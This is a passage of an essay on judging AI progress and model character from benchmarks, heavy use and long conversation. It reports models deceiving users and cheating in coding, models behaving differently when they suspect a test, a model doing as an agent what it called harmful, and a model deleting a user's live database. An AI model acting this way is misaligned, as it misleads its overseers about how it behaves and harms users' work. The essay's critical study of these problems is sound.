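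Thane Ruthenis's warning that an appealing personality can make a model seem smarter, which Willison quoted, comes from a "bear case", a pessimistic forecast of AI progress that Ruthenis published the same month. The warning still seems right, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow. It is a reason to distrust impressions, including the impression that little is changing. Much of the progress since then has been in areas where a model's personality can't affect the assessment, such as proofs that a computer checks line by line. Ruthenis's pessimism may be more accurate for essays or advice. AISI also thinks extra compute helps less where a model can't easily check its own work.

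OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people who tried it in ChatGPT were disappointed because they had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some of them weren't seeing it at its best, because the feature that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model broke for part of launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Mowshowitz argued that the launch gave people a false impression that progress had stalled, and METR's figures support him. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 four months earlier, which is almost exactly the increase expected from a seven-month doubling time. When companies release models every few months, each step can feel small even though the trend hasn't slowed.

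Willison (2026) was much more optimistic. After spending part of December trying out coding agents, he wrote on 4 January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 seemed to "represent an inflection point". He said small improvements had tipped the models across "an invisible capability line", so that they could now solve many harder coding problems.

His retrospective that November, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), reaffirms this. Opus 4.5 was the first model he had used in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that solved most of his daily problems without correction. METR's results fit his account. It estimated nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very rough, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could do almost all of METR's tasks. Ordinary users have the same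 difficulty judging a model that can do almost everything they give it.

Willison was judging coding, where he is an expert, and he was partly assessing his own work. His other observations were less reliable. For years he has asked each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. His talk *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026) shows that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 both did this terribly, so the test didn't reveal the change he had noticed in his work. His account has also changed slightly. In January he named GPT-5.2, a December release, as one of the November models, and he now names GPT-5.1.

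He had less success with games. In August 2026 he had Fable 5 build a game about a raccoon heist, which played badly, and a version by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra became dull after 90 seconds. In a talk on 25 September he reassured people that designing a fun game still seemed to need a human. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 three days earlier, and when he later told that model to make one of his games "a LOT more fun", it spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game. He found the result deeply entertaining. Willison still can't decide whether Fable 5.2 is another turning point or an incremental improvement, although he says he is getting a great deal done with it.

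These people's reports about their own work were mostly sound. They made mistakes when they judged AI in general by that work or assumed that a current weakness would last.

### Successes without a denominator

Sceptics say that enthusiasts extrapolate from selected examples. Willison, for instance, gave Claude access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and it located a beep to within about 40 centimetres. Nobody can work out a rate of progress from this example without knowing how often similar requests fail.

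The same complaint partly applied to AI companies' mathematical results. In August 2026, a commenter in the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that there was no good evidence on how many problems OpenAI had tried before announcing its Astra model's successes, and guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of them. The clearest success rate available came from FrontierMath's list of 50 open problems, of which AI had solved three.

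In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it completely solved about one in seventeen of the problems it was given. That is extraordinary for major open problems, but a mathematician who tried the model on just one of the 4,000 would probably have gotten no result.

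djbinder's count is harder to dismiss as cherry-picking, because it ranks problems by how often papers mention them and not by whether AI solved them. It covers only mathematics, however. A manager who wants to know how quickly AI is getting better at negotiating contracts can't read the answer off the number of famous conjectures it has settled.

### The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public

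If heavy use changes how people see the pace of AI progress, the staff of an AI company should see it differently from the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's employees with US adults. It found that 91% of staff but only 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. According to a Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the surveys took place in August 2026 with 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

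Staff may expect more because they use the models more, and the researchers suggest that the two groups have different experiences of AI's abilities. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff but only 26% of the public said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. These are self-reports, which METR found unreliable in its trials, but some of the difference could easily be real, since Anthropic's staff do a lot of programming and AI is unusually good at it.

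The surveys can't separate the effect of use from the other differences between the two groups. People who already expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic. Staff hear about research before the public does and may see models that nobody outside can try, like the ones Alpöge used for the Riemann hypothesis three months after the survey. They also work for a company whose value depends on AI continuing to improve, which could make optimism more comfortable. If use mainly gave staff a truer picture of current models, the groups would probably disagree more about what AI can do now.

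A better test would randomly give some members of the public several months of paid access and real work to do with it, then compare their forecasts with those of people who kept their usual tools. That would show whether heavy use changes what people expect. Testing whether it makes their forecasts more accurate would also require questions that resolve much sooner than 2030.

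## Judging a model's character from long conversation

A model's character is the set of dispositions and values it shows across many situations, such as a tendency to stay honest when honesty is awkward. Some people who have spent thousands of hours with models argue that long conversation reveals these traits and that tests mostly miss them.

There is a good case for judging a model's character from long conversation. Test designers choose their questions in advance, and a model can often infer which answer they prefer. In conversation, a user can follow up an odd answer, disagree, change the subject, or return to a point an hour later to see whether the model behaves the same way. A misleading persona is probably harder to maintain over fifty turns on unplanned subjects. Developers accept some of this argument. After the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to take its testers' unease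 more seriously, and Anthropic included a "largely qualitative section" on users' experiences in its description of Claude Mythos Preview.

### What janus reports about Opus 4.7

janus's old complaint about static tests was that they understated what GPT-3 could do. The newer complaint is that tests of a model's wellbeing teach it to pretend. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (2026), janus imagines a school that starts measuring whether its pupils are happy. A pupil who hates school could once get away with looking bored. Now the pupil's emotions affect the school's score, so the sensible thing to do is "HIDE. SMILE." and learn the right answers to the survey.

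If that is right, we learn little from Anthropic's own interviews with Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026. The model rated its circumstances at 4.5 out of 7, higher than any earlier Claude model had rated its own. janus, judging from conversation, called it "painfully, probably debilitatingly anxious and twitchy and paranoid and traumatized", with "remarkable intelligence and goodness" underneath.

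Outsiders can check some of the evidence. When users asked Opus 4.7 about subjects like memory loss, it used phrases that janus recognised, almost word for word, from the previous year's system prompt for Claude (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). Another heavy user, antra, gave Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 the same opening line about the retirement of old models and had each continue it eight times. Opus 4.7's eight continuations were all alike, and none of Opus 4.6's resembled them. Such a clean split would almost never happen by chance, so the two models do differ on that prompt. But a stock answer isn't evidence of anxiety, because Opus 4.7 may just have picked up Anthropic's preferred wording from its training data, which is one of the explanations janus suggests.

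janus also says that hostile users get worse results. In May 2026 janus wrote that "being an asshole" wasn't the only reason Opus 4.7 didn't work for people, but that it was "a sufficient reason". Mowshowitz gives a milder version as practical advice in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), telling readers to treat the model like a coworker and not to berate it. The support comes from anecdotes like those he collects in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* (2026). One developer thought that explaining why a task mattered made the model more rigorous. Another had found it uncooperative until he let it rewrite the background notes it was working from.

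These stories are consistent with janus's claim, but they also have more ordinary explanations. People who write to a model as they would to a colleague usually tell it more about the task, which may itself improve the results. People also get rude after a model has failed, so rudeness and bad results would go together even if rudeness did no harm. And Opus 4.7 had early problems, including a bug that kept inserting malware warnings into conversations and a setting in the chat app that often made it answer without any reasoning. A fair test would give the model the same tasks with the same information, politely and rudely, many times each. Until someone runs that test, the advice to be civil is easy to follow but weakly supported.

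janus has gone further than this. When Opus 4.6 deleted a user's live database, janus thought it had done so intentionally, at least at some subconscious level, because it was "angry and hurt". The model told the user that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy and hadn't checked. Models' explanations of their own mistakes aren't reliable, but careless guessing would produce exactly the same deletion, and it requires far fewer assumptions.

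Mowshowitz thinks people like janus often have vital insights, even when they sound crazy. He also worries that they mistake the model they meet in their own conversations for the true one, when it may be one mask among many. He ran into a similar problem after drafting his view that Opus 4.7 was telling Anthropic's evaluators what they wanted to hear. When he asked Opus 4.7, it told him basically the same thing, but he admits it might have been telling him what he wanted to hear.

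### A thousand hours, then two

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, makes the boldest claim for conversation. He says some people who have already spent over 1,000 hours with other models can judge a new one fairly well after two hours, and he counts himself and janus among them. In early 2026 he debated this with Gabriel Alfour, whose projects aim to get people to coordinate on slowing AI down, and they published the exchange unedited.

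When Dalrymple talks about judging a model, he mainly means judging how well it has understood what it is to be good. He believes that goodness is a "natural abstraction", a concept that very different minds would all arrive at if they were capable enough. He compares it to the integral in calculus, a simple idea that takes many tricks to use, and says aliens would probably have found mostly the same tricks. He thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, frontier models learned this concept and stopped merely mirroring human values. In his view, question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture this change at all. Realistic scenarios, such as having Claude run a vending machine, provide some information, but he finds it very hard to interpret without talking to the model.

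He hasn't always believed this. From 2016 to 2023, he took systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go, as strong evidence that strategic ability can develop without any morality. His confidence returned over the past year "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". He says he knows how suspicious that ought to make some people, including his 2024 self.

Dalrymple agrees that the models often try to deceive their users, and he wouldn't trust them in critical systems without formal verification, a mathematical proof that their output meets a specification. He compares them to a student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in the exam, though different ones from a student who hasn't understood it. He blames much of the deception in coding on training that rewarded cheating, and on system prompts full of threats and capital letters.

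This makes his claim very hard to test. If honest behaviour shows what the model has understood and dishonest behaviour is a side effect of training, almost anything the model does will fit the claim. To make it testable, he would have to say in advance which mistakes a model that understood goodness wouldn't make. He does predict that a lot of the confusion about morals, including the classic dilemmas, will be largely gone by 2032. That would be impressive, but it would be weak evidence that he can judge a new model in two hours.

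His method for choosing between explanations is more useful. He recommends giving the same context to different versions of a model, or to one version with different system prompts, and comparing the responses. Suppose a model refuses to praise a bad poem. If it stops refusing when you remove the system prompt, the instructions were probably responsible. If it still refuses under several prompts but the previous version praised the poem, the newer training is a better explanation. antra's comparison of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was a small experiment of this kind. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to study models' preferences in the same way, by changing one detail of a scenario at a time.

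The two-hour claim could also be tested. Several experienced users could each spend two hours with an unreleased model and independently write down what they expect of it. Researchers could then check whether these expectations agreed and whether they predicted how the model later behaved on real work. Russell and her colleagues could measure how well their readers spotted AI-written articles because they knew who had written each one. Dalrymple offers no comparable record, and the dialogue suggests that experienced users may not agree. Alfour, who has fine-tuned many models, finds Claude Opus "very deceptive", both in chat and when coding.

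### How long exposure changes the judge

Alfour's main objection is that long conversations with a model change the user. He thinks people's brains adapt to whatever they spend time on, much as a model is fine-tuned, or adjusted with further training. If B always follows A, people will think of B whenever they see A, whatever they officially believe. Someone who had to inspect thousands of portraits of Joe Biden would develop a taste in them. People also change their minds about whose reactions matter, and start to imagine what a frequent companion would say about each new idea. Alfour thinks neither intelligence nor a detached attitude protects anyone from this.

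Someone who spends a thousand hours with models may get better at judging them and may also start judging them by a different standard, and can't easily tell which has happened. Expertise in any field has this problem. Years of practice also change what a doctor notices, but the doctor's patients get better or worse, which corrects at least some of the errors. Someone judging whether a model is good gets much less correction.

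Dalrymple agrees that users change, but says models adapt to users much faster than users adapt to models. He says he has deliberately let himself adapt to get more information out of the models. Alfour thinks this feedback makes matters worse, because models tend to amplify the parts of a person's outlook that aren't "tethered to reality". Their disagreement extends beyond AI, since Dalrymple doesn't think the truth about good and evil should depend on what has happened in the world. Alfour says almost nobody he knows can reason abstractly for more than a few steps and stay correct, so he wants ideas to remain within one or two changes of something people can check.

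Dalrymple says he adjusts quickly when his beliefs conflict with what he observes. Alfour has heard communists and libertarians say the same in good faith. He says observations rarely contradict beliefs clearly, and people can absorb weak evidence by slightly amending what they already think.

They continued in the comments on the *Dialogue*, where Dalrymple advised users to insist on honesty and learn to detect "increasingly subtle deceptions" so that they could push back. Alfour called this harmful advice. He argued that a user who has stopped finding lies is more likely to have reached the limit of what they can notice than to have cured the model of lying. He would be more impressed if a user objected to a couple of lies and the model didn't replace them with subtler ones. Dalrymple answered that he had never claimed the deceptions stop, and that he still sees subtle ones every day, but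 he believes he can perceive a more truth-seeking tendency underneath them.

For these reasons, the number of hours spent in conversation can't show that Dalrymple's judgment of the models is right, though it may be. Alfour says he would value the impressions of someone who had put models in many real moral situations and recorded whether they acted well.

### Vendrov's dilemma

It matters who is right, because Dalrymple now thinks AI companies should let capabilities keep growing, including AI's ability to improve itself. He thinks the result is likely enough to be a good superintelligence to justify this, but says the benefits didn't outweigh the harms a year earlier.

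Ivan Vendrov described two possibilities on the forum LessWrong. If Dalrymple and janus are right, the technical side of alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals and values people intend) is basically solved, and the remaining task is to scale up the good models and hold back the bad ones. If they are wrong, it would be a very bad sign, because today's models have falsely convinced experts that the models would stay safe at any level of intelligence, a property those experts used to think extraordinarily hard to achieve.

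The replies took a range of positions in between. One commenter thought that talking to models gives some evidence that they will be aligned in the long run, but that Dalrymple is overconfident about it, as people often are. This seems the most natural reading. A pleasant, thoughtful conversation is more likely with a well-meaning model than with a hostile one, so it should be some evidence that the model means well. But it can't be strong evidence, because a model that had only learned to sound well-meaning would produce the same conversation.

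Another commenter suggested that people who spend this much time with models grow to love them, and that this love distorts their judgement even without any manipulation. Economists tend to play down what is horrifying about capitalism, and people fascinated by war do the same for war, although both usually know far more about their subject than everyone else. The commenter admitted to loving the models too. If this is right, users like janus could understand a model's behaviour extremely well and still misjudge how much to trust it.

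Good behaviour may also not last. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, couldn't see how anyone could have enough evidence that current models' behaviour would survive a major change in how AI works. Another commenter compared today's models to a hindbrain that evolution has just finished and is pleased with, shortly before the prefrontal cortex arrives. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists among the limitations of its own assessment that models' propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Even a perceptive user can't learn much about such changes from two hours with the current model.

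Raemon also suspected that talking to AIs so much had warped janus's judgement, citing janus's opinion of a comment that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working as an agent, had submitted on janus's essay *Simulators*. janus recounts in *All of janus's Comments + Replies* that Raemon rejected the comment at first and approved it a week later. janus vouched for it and thought its experiments were relevant and probably new, but Raemon thought it looked like the many AI-written reports on AI consciousness that the site rejects. Someone replied that this could just be a difference in taste, and Raemon acknowledged that janus might be seeing something real.

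One participant defended janus as someone with original ideas about language models that were only possible because of all the time spent with them. A sceptic replied that if these users understand models so well, they should be able to show outsiders software, art or engineering that other people can't get out of the models. "I do want to see some results", the sceptic wrote. Someone suggested jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, but couldn't find examples. Another reply suggested that the skill was more useful in the days of base models, when a clever prompt could transform the output, and that developers have since trained much of that benefit into the models.

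The point about original ideas is fair. janus noticed Opus 4.7's borrowed phrases, and anyone can compare them with the old system prompt. But someone can have good ideas about models without being a reliable judge of their values.

### When the model suspects a test

Formal tests have a serious weakness of their own, called evaluation awareness. A model may recognise that it is probably being tested and behave differently, as a driver might near a speed camera. Good results may then show only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

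Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that it is becoming more common for models' choices to be connected to an awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos, which has restricted access, and Fable, which is public, as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. In automated tests of Mythos's behaviour, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

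cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates what this awareness does to the model's behaviour. The 43% doesn't tell us whether Mythos 5.2 acts better or worse when it suspects a test, or by how much. A model could in principle recognise every test and still behave as it always does, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. Without knowing the size of the effect, it is hard to say how much to discount the good results.

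This is a weaker argument for conversation than it might seem, because a model may also recognise a probing conversation as a test, since few ordinary users spend two hours asking about the nature of goodness. The model can also pick up many clues about who is asking and what they hope to hear. A reader of Mowshowitz's review described an elderly mother who was cleaning up a messy dataset with Claude and asked whether it would like to stop for a crossword. The reader said that Claude will gladly accept in that setting and call the work torturous, which it hadn't told Anthropic's interviewers. Claude may have been franker with her or just agreeing with someone kind.

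Anthropic's longer interviews with Opus 4.7 had the same problem. In automated interviews, the model's only concern was that it couldn't end conversations everywhere it was deployed. When it could read a draft of Anthropic's report and ask questions, it raised several more, including the possibility of being trained to sound content. But Chris Olah of Anthropic explained that the model was answering a question about what the company might do in future, and according to Mowshowitz, the model raised the concern about training only after reading a draft that mentioned it.

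What a model says can also differ from what it does. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 often called an action harmful when asked about it separately, yet took that action when working as an agent. Someone who had only discussed the action with the model would have wrongly expected the model not to take it. Conversation is a reasonable way to learn how a model talks about right and wrong, but finding out what it will do with a company's passwords requires observing how it acts when it has them.

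### Researchers who stay away

Vendrov suggested keeping a "strategic reserve" of AI safety researchers who don't talk to models, at least if the models have misled people like Dalrymple. Dalrymple supports the idea. In late 2024 he was already discouraging people from investigating models by talking to them, and he still thinks some people should refuse to, in case the models are changing the beliefs of everyone who does. He also wants people who haven't been influenced by models to help decide which ideas of goodness society accepts. He concedes that he would have stayed away from models if his "epistemic integrity" had been the priority, but he thinks it matters more that he is unusually well suited to understanding them. Alfour thinks Dalrymple badly underrates how much his integrity matters.

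Avoiding AI output completely would be difficult. One LessWrong commenter had avoided much direct contact with models but realised that janus had selected or spread a substantial share of the AI output they had ever read. The commenter decided to stop reading janus altogether and hoped that more than one or two researchers would do the same.

By abstaining, these researchers would give up the first-hand knowledge that Mollick and Mowshowitz recommend. Abstaining makes little sense for someone who wants to know whether a model can check references, but more for a small group whose job is to decide whether a model is safe to trust with power. The group could work from logs of what models did as agents and from experiments whose designers fixed the scoring in advance. They would still depend on other people to run the experiments, and most of those people would be talking to models all day.
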